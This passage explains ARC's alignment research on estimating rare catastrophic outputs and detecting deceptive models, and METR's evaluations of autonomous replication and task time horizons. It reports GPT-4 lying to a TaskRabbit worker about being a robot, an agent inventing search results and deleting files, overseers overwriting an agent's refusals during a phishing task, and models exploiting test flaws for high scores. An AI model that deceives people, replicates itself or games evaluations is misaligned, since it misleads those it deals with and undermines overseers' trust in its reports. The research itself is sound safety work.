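A short explanation can still be too hard to find, like the factors of RSA-2048 or the key to a hidden backdoor. ARC therefore kept Christiano's 2022 idea of building the explanation alongside the network. The method would start with a general explanation that has many adjustable parameters. Each time training changed the network, a similar process would adjust the explanation to reduce the total surprise. The extra computation would be an alignment tax, so it has to remain a modest share of the compute used for training.

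According to Matolcsi, people at ARC usually gave the whole plan a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, while he put it at about zero. His greatest worry was what he called empirical regularities. A language model given "Barack" predicts "Obama" because of events in the outside world, and nothing inside the model explains why those events happened. An explanation of the model has to include some facts of this kind without explaining them. But if it also includes "the model behaves well whenever people ask it to" as an unexplained fact, it is useless for detecting deception.

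ARC's answer at the time was to give the search a limited budget and have it explain the most important things first. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define importance correctly. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth, but has never connected the two. Deriving both from gravity would improve the explanation, so the search might use its budget to rediscover Newton's theory and leave the model's deception unexplained. The search should explain only what the model understands, but Matolcsi was not sure that this made sense.

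He had a related worry about explanations that rely on goals. People can reasonably expect a shop to have food without knowing where it came from, because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. An explanation of a complicated plan will need similar shortcuts, but "a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" is true whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the camera. He also pointed out that companies often build new systems on an existing base model. If nobody built an explanation while that model was training, ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

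One of ARC's researchers first replied that the organisation could make a lot of progress before it had to deal with empirical regularities. After discussing it with colleagues, he conceded that Matolcsi was basically right. Any model realistic enough to pose an alignment problem will have learned from real data, so every useful application will have to deal with empirical regularities. He still preferred to start with networks that do purely mathematical tasks, where everything can in principle be explained, because he thought this would make the later difficulties more concrete.

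In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave Matolcsi bolder answers. ARC now requires an explanation for every fact about a pure computation. For instance, it should be possible to work out how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning against a given opponent more accurately than by playing out games. ARC also no longer needs to divide the explanation between important and unimportant facts. A network with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation of about the same size, built up during training. If someone asked about a minor detail that the explanation left out, the estimator would spend more computing time on the question.

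ARC would leave only facts about the training data unexplained, and would prefer the simplest ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but the fact that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. Searching for simple facts should therefore mean accepting the first without explanation and looking for reasons behind the second.

This is a better answer than ARC had in 2025, because it no longer relies on someone deciding in advance what matters. But the researcher admitted it makes the plan look much more ambitious, since ARC now has to explain everything a network computes. He also said choosing which facts about the data to model still involves a trade-off, and that ARC had not tested its approach to this. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge. In 2025 he had said he would be impressed by a single method that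 explains several networks trained for different mathematical tasks. ARC's results on random networks do not meet that standard, because a random network has not learned a task.

### An objection from physics

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who had spent about three months at ARC, questioned whether ARC should start with a general theory of explanation. In a comment on ARC's overview of its research, he compared its position to that of Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from simple computer programs called cellular automata. Cellular automata may well be interesting, but that is not evidence that physics rests on them. Vaintrob likewise thought heuristic arguments were worth studying but saw no results to justify making the rest of ARC's plan depend on them.

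Vaintrob's alternative came from the history of physics. In his telling, physicists first noticed that some materials behave alike on a large scale despite differences in their details. They then worked out which simplifications still hold when those details change slightly, and developed a general theory from these cases. He wanted ARC to do the same with particular networks. For example, an image model has to treat some of the texture in a cat's fur as random, and ARC had no guess about which independence assumption would capture this.

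Jacob Hilton called this probably the best critique of ARC's research since its work on heuristic explanations began. He was comfortable defending only the modest claim that explanations should be mathematical rather than expressed in human language. An advanced AI may have concepts that people have no words for, and researchers who explain networks in words had so far rarely beaten simpler methods on practical tasks. He also argued that because a simple automatic process produces the network, a similar process might be able to explain it. He considered the presumption of independence a reasonable best guess, but thought ARC had concentrated too much on the formal conditions on estimators.

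Hilton's concession matters because those conditions had been central to the 2022 programme. His remaining argument supports looking for automatic explanations, but a simple process may still produce results that are impractical to explain. Vaintrob also rejected the comparison with practical baselines because, by that standard, Darwin would have deserved no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops.

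Vaintrob later withdrew part of his criticism. He had thought it hopeless to combine logic and statistics in one theory, but a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson helped him see why the no-coincidence principle needs both. If a circuit never outputs zero, the reason may be a theorem, a statistical tendency in its gates, or a mixture of the two. He still expected any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to fail, since some true statements have no proof and cryptography can hide the reasons for others. He thought less ambitious versions could still be useful for particular kinds of network, and wanted ARC to spend more time on experiments with those.

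## Estimating rare failures and competing with random sampling

Researchers can use an explanation of a neural network to predict how often the network will do something catastrophic. Developers would normally run the network on many random inputs and count the failures. But if a failure happens once in a billion inputs, a million runs have only a 0.1 per cent chance of producing one. Low probability estimation (LPE) is the problem of estimating the rate of failures that are too rare to find by random sampling.

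### Failures too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives several reasons to care about such rare events. A model may receive far more inputs in use than in training. Circumstances may change so that the event becomes more common, or an attacker may look for inputs that cause it. The model may also be deceptively aligned.

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk published in October 2025, Hilton gave the example of a model that works out the year from its input and behaves well until it concludes that it is 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model may notice other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president. Hilton suggested choosing the names and other details at random, so that at least a few of the possible articles might look convincing. A good estimate would then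 show that the model sometimes misbehaves on these inputs, even if nobody can find one that makes it do so.

ARC wants to use such estimates in adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains the model not to fail on them. A second AI system, the catastrophe detector, labels each output as catastrophic or harmless. One process adjusts the range of inputs to make catastrophes more common, while another adjusts the model to make them rarer. The detector may be much slower than the model, so developers can't run it on every output after deployment. During training, they need to know how often catastrophes occur, and sampling is far too slow to measure this when catastrophes are rare.

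ARC uses a simple example to show how knowledge of a network's structure could help. Suppose the detector labels an output catastrophic only if three things are true of it, and each is true for one input in a million. If the three are independent, the rate of catastrophes is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each rate with about a million runs, or about 3 million in total, and then multiply the results.

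Three million runs is a bare minimum, since a million runs have a 37 per cent chance of missing a one-in-a-million event. The saving also requires the three events to be independent. If one feature of the input causes all three, they happen together once in a million inputs, and multiplying their probabilities gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of a trillion. An explanation of the network would have to include such a connection.

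Even an accurate estimate would leave some problems unsolved. A model cleverer than the detector might fool it, and ARC has mostly set aside its proposed remedy, mechanistic anomaly detection. Wu and Hilton also noted that a very wide range of inputs could make a model cause a catastrophe by accident, so catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough to exclude such accidents. When a listener objected that real threats involve long, complicated interactions, Hilton agreed that a useful method must handle these, including programs that the model writes and runs, and said this sounded "scarily ambitious".

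### A first test on small language models

Gabriel Wu and Hilton tested LPE on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose a target token, such as "tree", and asked how often the model would rank it as the most likely next token. The inputs were random token strings of eight kinds, including English words, Spanish words and fragments of computer code. For each model and kind of input, they picked 256 targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs, but allowed each method computation equivalent to only 65,536 runs.

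Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target more common and then corrects for the change. If *p* is the original probability of an input and *q* its new probability, an input that produces the target gets a weight of *p*/*q*. For example, an input that originally came up once in a billion draws and now comes up once in a thousand gets a weight of one millionth. The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations and can give an estimate without finding an input that produces the target.

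| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, token by token | Makes tokens that favour the target more common, treating each position separately | Better of the two importance samplers on smaller models |
| Importance sampling by random walk | Replaces one token at a time, and can find combinations that work together | Better of the two on larger models |
| Splitting activations | Splits the activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part | Worse than both importance samplers |
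| Fitting a bell curve | Extrapolates the gap between the target's score and the highest score | Barely better than always guessing the same number |

The method that splits activations in two applies the presumption of independence to the parts. Pairing the parts from 65,536 inputs could in principle produce about 4.3 billion combinations, and a sorting trick avoids going through them one by one.

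To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability *p* to the estimate *q* (here *q* is the estimate, not the probability of an input):

$$D(p,q) = \frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of about 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of about 1.4. Many raw estimates were zero, which would make the loss infinite, so the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula.

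This was a negative result for ARC's approach, because the method inspired by its ideas did worse than methods that search for bad inputs. But it was a first experiment and a weak test of those ideas. Hilton acknowledged that splitting activations uses only the last hidden layer, whereas ARC hopes to use the structure of the whole network. The setting was also very simple, with independent input tokens and a single output token that a developer could easily filter out.

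Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling can fail completely. It fails, for example, when a model applies SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, to its input, because nobody can feasibly find an input that leads to a chosen output. Yet that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is also ordinary adversarial training, whereas lowering an estimate based on activations would be a new way to make bad behaviour rarer.

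A July 2026 follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found faults in both types of method. It reports that importance sampling often finds no input for the rarest targets, so its estimates are zero. Splitting activations tends to overestimate rare events, because two parts can be uncorrelated without being independent. The paper proposes breaking a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplying their probabilities. For example, nine steps that each succeed one time in ten would give a probability of one in a billion.

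### The matching sampling principle

After the language model experiments, ARC went back to simpler networks and asked more precisely how mechanistic estimates, which are deduced from a network's structure, compare with random sampling. Sampling gives a reliable estimate without any understanding of the network, because random samples are usually representative. The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling in the same time.

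The first version of the principle concerns a network with parameters θ and a number ε that sets the desired accuracy. For comparison, sampling runs the network on 1/ε² random inputs. The principle says that each type of network has an estimator G, and each choice of θ has an explanation π that is not much longer than θ itself. Given θ, π and ε, the estimator must meet three conditions:

- It takes no longer than 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
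- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the expected squared error of sampling.
- It is mechanistic.

If ε is 0.01, the estimator has about as much time as it takes to run the network 10,000 times. If the network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25, and the estimate's error must be at most 0.005.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", though Hilton says its researchers can classify most cases with some confidence. According to Winer, an estimator can check randomly chosen inputs and still be mechanistic, as long as its estimate does not depend on assuming that the other inputs resemble them.

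ARC thinks such a cautious method can compete with random sampling because any large discrepancy should have a cause. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, a simple calculation predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, and the true figure is 49 per cent. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. The cause might be that several gates use the same inputs, a fact that an explanation can include. Or it might be that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. Once the explanation includes the fact that only these bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer.

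The second case also shows why ARC does not claim that a mechanistic estimate always beats sampling by a wide margin. If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator checks half the combinations and treats the others as coin flips. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 for sampling. ARC expects a much bigger advantage on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

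### Stopping the explanation from giving away the answer

The first version of the principle is flawed because the explanation can simply include the network's average output, and the estimator can return it without having learned anything about the network.

ARC's solution is to ask many questions instead of one. The network now has two inputs, a context *c* and an ordinary input *x*, and the estimator has to find the average output over *x* for a context chosen at random. A context of only 20 bits gives about a million different questions, and a short explanation of a small network has no room for a million answers. The error condition becomes

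$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

where *M*<sub>θ</sub>(*c*, *x*) is the network's output. The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts. If it had to be accurate for every context, someone could choose one that encodes a complicated computer program, and the explanation could not help because it does not depend on *c*.

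Under this version, a good explanation exists, but it may be impossible to find. ARC therefore has another version, in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains. This algorithm has access to all the random choices made in training, and its running time must be at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it takes as long as training, the alignment tax is 100 per cent. ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe, though Leike thought that a far lower tax might be too high.

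The estimator does not have to verify the explanation. Suppose training tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An algorithm that tracked this process can report the high average, but may have no short proof of it. ARC considered requiring proof, but the estimator would then need extra time in proportion to the number of parameters, which ARC does not expect to be feasible. Developers therefore need a record of training that they can trust.

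### Half-spaces and random products

ARC first tried to match sampling on a geometric problem. Each of *k* random directions divides a space of *n* dimensions in half, and the task is to estimate what share of the space lies on the chosen side of every cut. If the cuts were unrelated, ten of them would leave 1/1,024 of the space, but a particular set will leave somewhat more or less. This share is also the probability that every output of a one-layer network is positive.

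ARC's method uses a polynomial to approximate the region that remains after each cut. It multiplies in one cut at a time and drops the high-degree terms to keep the polynomial short. With 100 dimensions and enough time for a million samples, it keeps terms up to degree three. The obvious way to find the best polynomial would take about a trillion steps here, so ARC had to find a faster one. In the 2025 talk, Hilton said that the method beat sampling in experiments, and that ARC had proved the method's error falls at least as fast as sampling's when both get more time.

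ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the method to other problems that involve multiplying many random factors. One is estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has. Another is estimating the permanent of a grid of numbers, which is the sum of the products obtained by choosing one number from each row and column in every possible way. After each multiplication, the method keeps the information likely to matter most once the remaining factors are included.

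The methods match or beat sampling up to logarithmic factors, except for permanents of grids of 0s and 1s, where they do worse than that. In 2025 ARC listed permanents of grids of +1s and −1s among its solved problems, but it later called that case trivial. These problems all have a lot of symmetry, and ARC has generally succeeded only on problems with enough symmetry.

### Random networks with several layers

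In May 2026 ARC published a result about actual neural networks, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the language model experiments. The paper studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. In an MLP, every number in a layer is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer, usually with negative results replaced by zero. The task is to estimate each output's average when the inputs follow a bell curve.

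Their algorithm applies cumulant propagation to the weights and never runs the network. The researchers choose *K*, the size of the largest groups of numbers to track, and the error shrinks like 1/*n*<sup>*K*</sup> as the width *n*, the number of values in each layer, grows. To reach a squared error of about ε², the best version takes time proportional to

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{instead of sampling's}\quad \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

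The algorithm is therefore faster by a factor of about *n*. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and replaces the usual rule for handling negative numbers with a polynomial. It also applies only when ε² is no larger than about 1/*n*². For a network of width 256, that limit is roughly the accuracy that sampling reaches with 65,000 runs.

The proof guarantees that the algorithm will beat sampling once a network is wide enough, but it does not give the required width. The researchers therefore tested networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, using about 17 billion samples to find the true averages. At width 256, the algorithm's advantage shrank as depth increased.

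| Hidden layers | Best algorithms compared with sampling, for the same amount of computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Start to do worse than sampling when *K* reaches 4 |

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)<sup>*K*</sup>, where *L* is the number of hidden layers and *n* is the width. If *K* is 4, doubling the depth would make this bound 16 times larger, and doubling the width too would cancel the increase. They do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when depth grows along with width, or when a network stays narrow and the required accuracy keeps rising. In narrow networks, tracking larger groups can make the estimate worse.

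The comparison counts arithmetic operations, not running time. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers did not try to optimise it for real hardware. They expect that more programming work would fix this.

The experiment most relevant to ARC's purposes concerns rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of four-layer networks so that an output counted only when it exceeded a high threshold. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples need. Its error was below 30 per cent of the true value for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which is 100 times rarer than sampling can handle with the same computation. It continued to beat all the other methods until the probability fell to about one in 57 million.

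Here ARC's approach beat sampling by a wide margin at estimating rare failures, whereas its advantage on language models had been modest. But random networks are the easiest case for it because, as ARC points out, they have no learned structure, so the estimator needs no explanation of the network. The result supports the claim that mechanistic estimates can compete with sampling, but it does not test whether anyone can find the explanations that a trained network would require.

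### What changes when a network learns

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Networks start training with random weights, so ARC can already make an estimate at that point for a wide network with few layers. The next step is to update the estimator each time training changes the weights. ARC expects this to be much harder, because training can make relationships among large groups of numbers important, and its algorithm leaves those relationships out.

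In an experiment in the 2026 paper, the researchers trained a small network to imitate a random one by minimising a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggested that this was because the estimates are only reliable for random weights, and the small network's weights become less random as it learns.

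If the method worked throughout training, it could produce models that behave differently in rare situations from models trained in the ordinary way. A dangerous event may never occur during ordinary training, so the model does not learn to avoid it. An estimate based on the weights could show that the event is possible before it happens.

In 2025 ARC also made partial progress on a network with two layers of weights, where training adjusts only the second. ARC's explanation of this network provides tables of coefficients that describe what the network computes, and ARC believes it can build these tables during training. It has yet to find a way to sum an infinite series based on the tables quickly enough. Even a complete solution would cover only networks with a very wide hidden layer.

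ARC has also studied much smaller networks that are fully trained. In early 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that had learned simple algorithmic tasks. The largest model that ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They have to know what a complete explanation looks like before they can automate the search for one, and so far they know this only for extremely small models.

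### A public contest

In May 2026 ARC launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which invites other people to improve on its estimates for deeper random networks. It runs the challenge with AIcrowd, a platform that hosts machine learning contests. The initial networks have width 256 and eight hidden layers, a size at which ARC's methods start to perform poorly. Contestants submit an algorithm that receives a network's weights and estimates its average outputs. The algorithm may use about 34 billion arithmetic operations per network, enough to run the network on roughly 33,000 samples.

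Contestants may use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expects the best algorithms to avoid it. The score is the squared error multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used, or by one half if that fraction is smaller. The final ranking uses new networks, so that tuning an algorithm to the earlier ones gives no advantage. Of the $100,000 in prizes, $80,000 goes to the three best scores and $20,000 to the algorithm that most advances ARC's research.

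ARC encouraged contestants to use language models, partly to find out how much the models can contribute now that some of ARC's problems have a clear score to improve. The organisers planned to announce the results on 1 October 2026, but none are listed on ARC's blog. A win for sampling would be evidence against ARC's expectation for networks of this size.

### Real data and something to aim for

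Networks like ChatGPT receive questions from people rather than numbers drawn from a bell curve, so an estimate of how they behave in use also depends on what people ask. Matolcsi's objection about empirical regularities therefore applies to LPE too.

Winer replied in June 2026 that ARC can learn about the data from samples as long as it analyses the model mechanistically. Training has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nobody has shaped the world that way. In his simplest example, the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown mean. Researchers can estimate the mean from samples, then calculate the model's average output from its weights. This takes fewer samples than running the model on each sample and averaging the outputs.

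The reply explains why sampling the data doesn't necessarily hide a deceptive model, but real questions do not follow a simple curve. The reply also seems less convincing when an attacker writes the inputs. ARC had spent very little time on concrete problems like these, though Winer thought they had recently become well defined enough to work on.

ARC's plan also requires a mathematical function for the estimator to estimate. This function scores outputs or states of the world, and may be too slow to use directly. Winer favours an AI that keeps its user safe and leaves difficult questions to the user's future self. The function would then have to distinguish between making the world better and merely persuading the user that it is better. He considers this the most neglected part of the agenda and does not expect ARC to be able to test solutions for years.

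### A test that ARC could fail

ARC made the 2025 change because it thought it needed a way to tell whether its methods were good enough. It wrote that it had previously had "no particular benchmark" for this. Hilton said it had always been confusing why an explanation had to meet particular formal conditions, such as reducing surprise. Under the new standard, an explanation is good if it makes accurate estimates possible, and anyone can check those estimates against the results of sampling.

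Cumulant propagation dates from 2022, but the simple version does worse than sampling on wide random networks. Different numbers in a layer are only weakly related, but each number is strongly related to itself, so the algorithm has to calculate those self-relationships more carefully. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and another adjustment, the error stopped shrinking as the networks grew wider. ARC says the goal of beating sampling led it to these details.

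The general principle is harder to test than its individual cases, because nobody has defined "mechanistic" and a failure to find an estimator does not prove that none exists. ARC has also chosen which cases to try first, and its clearest successes are on problems that need no explanation. It still needs simple examples in which someone points out a network's structure and the estimator uses it. Winer wrote that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag" for the agenda. In June 2026 ARC had no non-trivial example that it fully understood.

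## The evaluations team that became METR

While ARC's theorists looked for a way to explain any neural network, AI companies kept releasing more capable ones. From 2022, ARC also had a team, led by Beth Barnes, that tested whether existing models could cause a catastrophe. The team was called ARC Evals (short for evaluations) and later became METR.

### Testing before anyone has solved alignment

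ARC Evals borrowed little from ARC's theory. In 2023 it described its work as "largely siloed" from the rest of ARC, though Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, advised it. The team thought it "very plausible" that AI systems would end up pursuing goals at odds with a thriving civilisation, and that events might move too fast for people to wait and see. Alignment research might finish too late, so the team argued that developers needed tests to help them notice when a model had become dangerous. It also thought that a company should not decide alone whether to build or release a model that could cause a global catastrophe.

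In the 2023 talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes gave two likely reasons why a company might build such a model. It might wrongly believe the model is safe, or it might know the risk but fear that a competitor will do something just as dangerous. A reliable test would correct the mistaken belief. It would also ease the competitive pressure if companies agreed in advance on the precautions each would take once a model passed a certain threshold. Barnes thought companies that disagreed about the danger might still make such an agreement, because a company that expects no alarming results for years gives up little by promising to act on them.

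This plan doesn't require anyone to know a model's goals. When Barnes's team tried to get models of the time to do dangerous things, the models rarely refused. "The only reason we feel safe is because the model's not actually able to," she said. She expected alignment to matter once models became capable enough, and evaluators would then have to ask whether a model was behaving well only until it had a chance to misbehave. Evaluations could therefore postpone the need to solve the problem ARC's theorists were working on, but not remove it.

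### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

Barnes's team looked for a step common to many catastrophe scenarios and chose autonomous replication, in which an AI keeps itself running on a rented server, obtains money and computing power, and uses them to make more copies of itself. This might begin when someone steals or leaks the model's parameters, or the AI might send requests to the company's own service and go unnoticed among millions of customers. The threat model leaves out some other dangers, such as a model that can't act on its own but helps someone build a biological weapon. Barnes said the team would have liked to cover these too but lacked the staff.

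In early 2023 the team tested GPT-4, before its release, and Anthropic's Claude. The researchers wrote a program that repeatedly prompted the model for its next action and carried it out. The model could run code, reason in writing or delegate a task to a new copy of itself. They then split self-replication into smaller jobs, such as renting a server, installing a language model on it, or writing a convincing scam message.

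Barnes showed how such a job can fail with an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The model had to add a display to the program that ran it, showing how much more text it could take in. It sensibly asked a copy of itself to find where the program already dealt with this. The copy searched the file and found nothing, but reported matches and made up a summary of them. On other occasions the model decided to delete all the files on its server.

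Researchers checked each action for safety and made up the results of any that might do harm. For example, if the model sent an email to a victim, a researcher received it and replied in the victim's place. The researchers also adjusted the instructions when the model got stuck, and sometimes corrected a few mistakes to see whether it could then finish the job or would make new ones. These corrections gave them an idea of how far the model was from succeeding, but Barnes conceded that they made the results subjective, which is a serious drawback if a company's permission to continue depends on those results. Cost worried her less, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford a few per cent more for checks.

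According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC found the versions it tested "ineffective" at autonomous replication in preliminary experiments. Those versions had been held back by how much text they could take in and how well they solved problems, and the released version was better at both. The team had also not yet fine-tuned models (trained them further) to overcome their weaknesses, and it said it had not completed an authoritative evaluation of any model. The result was good evidence about the agents the researchers had built, but weaker evidence about what other people could do with the released model. Barnes told Filan (2024), in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that the team had tried to forecast this. The public found fewer hidden abilities in GPT-4 than the team had expected.

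Some critics feared that the test itself might cause a disaster. ARC answered that releasing GPT-4 was far riskier than testing it, and that underestimating a model was more likely to harm people than an accident during an evaluation was.

### The CAPTCHA story

One exchange during the evaluation became much better known than the result. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not admit to being one, and claimed to have a visual impairment.

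*AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit login and suggested hiring a worker, although people often retell the story as if GPT-4 had come up with the whole scheme. The lie itself appears to have been the model's own, so the episode is evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a person when the truth would have hindered its task, but not that it could replicate. A CAPTCHA is only one of many obstacles to replication, and the model's more complicated plans tended to fail.

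### A dozen tasks

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, including Barnes and Christiano, made the test more systematic in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They added adaptation to the threat model, so an AI also has to notice when a strategy is failing and try another. They did not require the AI to be able to escape from its developer, because someone might steal it.

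The researchers built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Claude, and gave each 12 tasks, for 48 runs in all. The tasks ranged from trivial to nearly as hard as replication.

| Task | What the researchers supplied or simulated |
|---|---|
| Find the password for an email address among the files on a computer | The files |
| Count the dogs in a picture | The picture, though the agent had to find software or a person to look at it |
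| Make a phone call and say a given phrase | An account with a telephone service, but no instructions for using it |
| Install an open language model on a rented server | An account with the server company |
| Get a particular student's university login with a fake email | An email account, a debit card and the student's replies |
| Retrain a language model to handle longer texts | An account with the server company |

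The team deliberately chose 12 tasks that were easier than surviving in the real world. An agent that could replicate and adapt should manage most or all of them, so an agent that fails most of them is probably a long way from being able to replicate and adapt. All four agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but could not recover when something went wrong.

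In the fake email task, one of the GPT-4 agents took more than a hundred actions to trick a Harvard student, who had agreed to take part. It began by researching a different person with the same name, and based its email on what it found. The agent refused to continue ten times, in about 6 per cent of its actions. A human overseer replaced each refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and the agent usually went on. The researchers did this to measure what the agent could do, even if it refused.

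Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of replicating, but they did not extend this conclusion to the underlying models, because someone could write a better program around the same model or fine-tune it. Even fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose might help. They also warned that, unless developers ran further tests during training, the results gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, which might be trained with 100 times as much effective computing power.

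Publishing such work may also help people build more dangerous agents. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* acknowledges that the creator of Auto-GPT, an early program for running GPT-4 as an agent, said a description of such work had inspired him. The team published anyway because it thought society would otherwise be worse at recognising dangerous models. Barnes thought the work did little harm as long as it remained small compared with what companies and the public were already doing to make models more capable.

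### Leaving ARC

METR described its separation from ARC in late 2023 as the end of an incubation period, which fits how the two groups already worked. Christiano and the theorists stayed at ARC, and Barnes's team became an independent non-profit. In April 2024 Emma Abele became METR's executive director and Barnes its head of research. Christiano served as a technical adviser and board member, but METR's page *Paul Christiano* lists him as no longer affiliated.

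METR has since grown much larger than ARC, where it began. In August 2026 it reported that donors had committed about $71 million in six months. Its staff now includes Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of ARC's first report.

### Promises that depend on a test

In September 2023, a week after it announced the separation, the team published the basic components of a responsible scaling policy. In such a policy, a company states which capabilities its current protections can handle and how it will test for more dangerous ones. It also promises to stop deploying or scaling up its models if they exceed those capabilities before better protections are ready. The idea applies Barnes's argument about advance agreements. In an earlier sketch of such protections, ARC Evals said that a model able to replicate itself would need strong security against theft, close monitoring, and evidence that it consistently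 did what its developers wanted.

Barnes planned for evaluators to write such standards in detail, persuade a few friendly companies to adopt them, and then ask governments to make them mandatory. The first half went well. By February 2025, METR's list of companies with published safety policies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. But these policies are voluntary, and companies can change the thresholds they set for themselves.

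The promises also depend on tests that are hard to design. One threshold the team considered was making a model run more efficiently, by as much as a top engineer could in a day. A research engineer from Anthropic tried a task of this sort and scored zero because they spent the whole time on an ambitious approach that didn't work. A model might fail for an equally uninformative reason, or pass because it had seen something similar in training. Barnes said such tests have many of the same problems as job interviews.

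### How METR computes a time horizon

A pass or fail on a dozen tasks reveals little about how quickly models are improving. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, puts them all on one scale. The researchers first find out how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

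$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6. The curve then predicts that it will succeed at 77 per cent of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 23 per cent of those that take four hours, and 80 per cent of those that take about 12 minutes. The model fails at half of the tasks that take a person an hour, so a 60-minute horizon doesn't mean that it can reliably replace an hour of someone's work. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, and the model may finish an hour-long task in five minutes.

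*The most important graph in AI right now*, a 2025 interview with Barnes, put the horizon of the best models at one hour, up from 30 minutes seven months earlier and 15 minutes seven months before that. Growth then sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though a correction that March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The first three figures below come from the January table and the other two from later measurements.

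| Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |

The last figure is a lower bound because METR has nearly run out of tasks that are hard enough. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in June it said its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. If a model completes almost every task, the researchers can't tell at what task length its success rate would start to fall.

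Cheating also complicates the measurement. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes models that exploited flaws in its tests to get high scores, even though they knew the user did not want this. The researchers caught many of these cases by reading the models' written reasoning.

Barnes and her colleagues were right to warn in 2023 that their results would not hold for long. GPT-4 could do half of the tasks that take a person three or four minutes, and three years later the best models could do half of those that take two working days. These are mostly software tasks, so the figures do not show that a model could survive on its own. But the argument that models are too weak to be dangerous has become much harder to defend.

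### Checking Anthropic's argument

As models became more capable, METR began to examine companies' arguments that their models are safe. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with its conclusion, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not support it.

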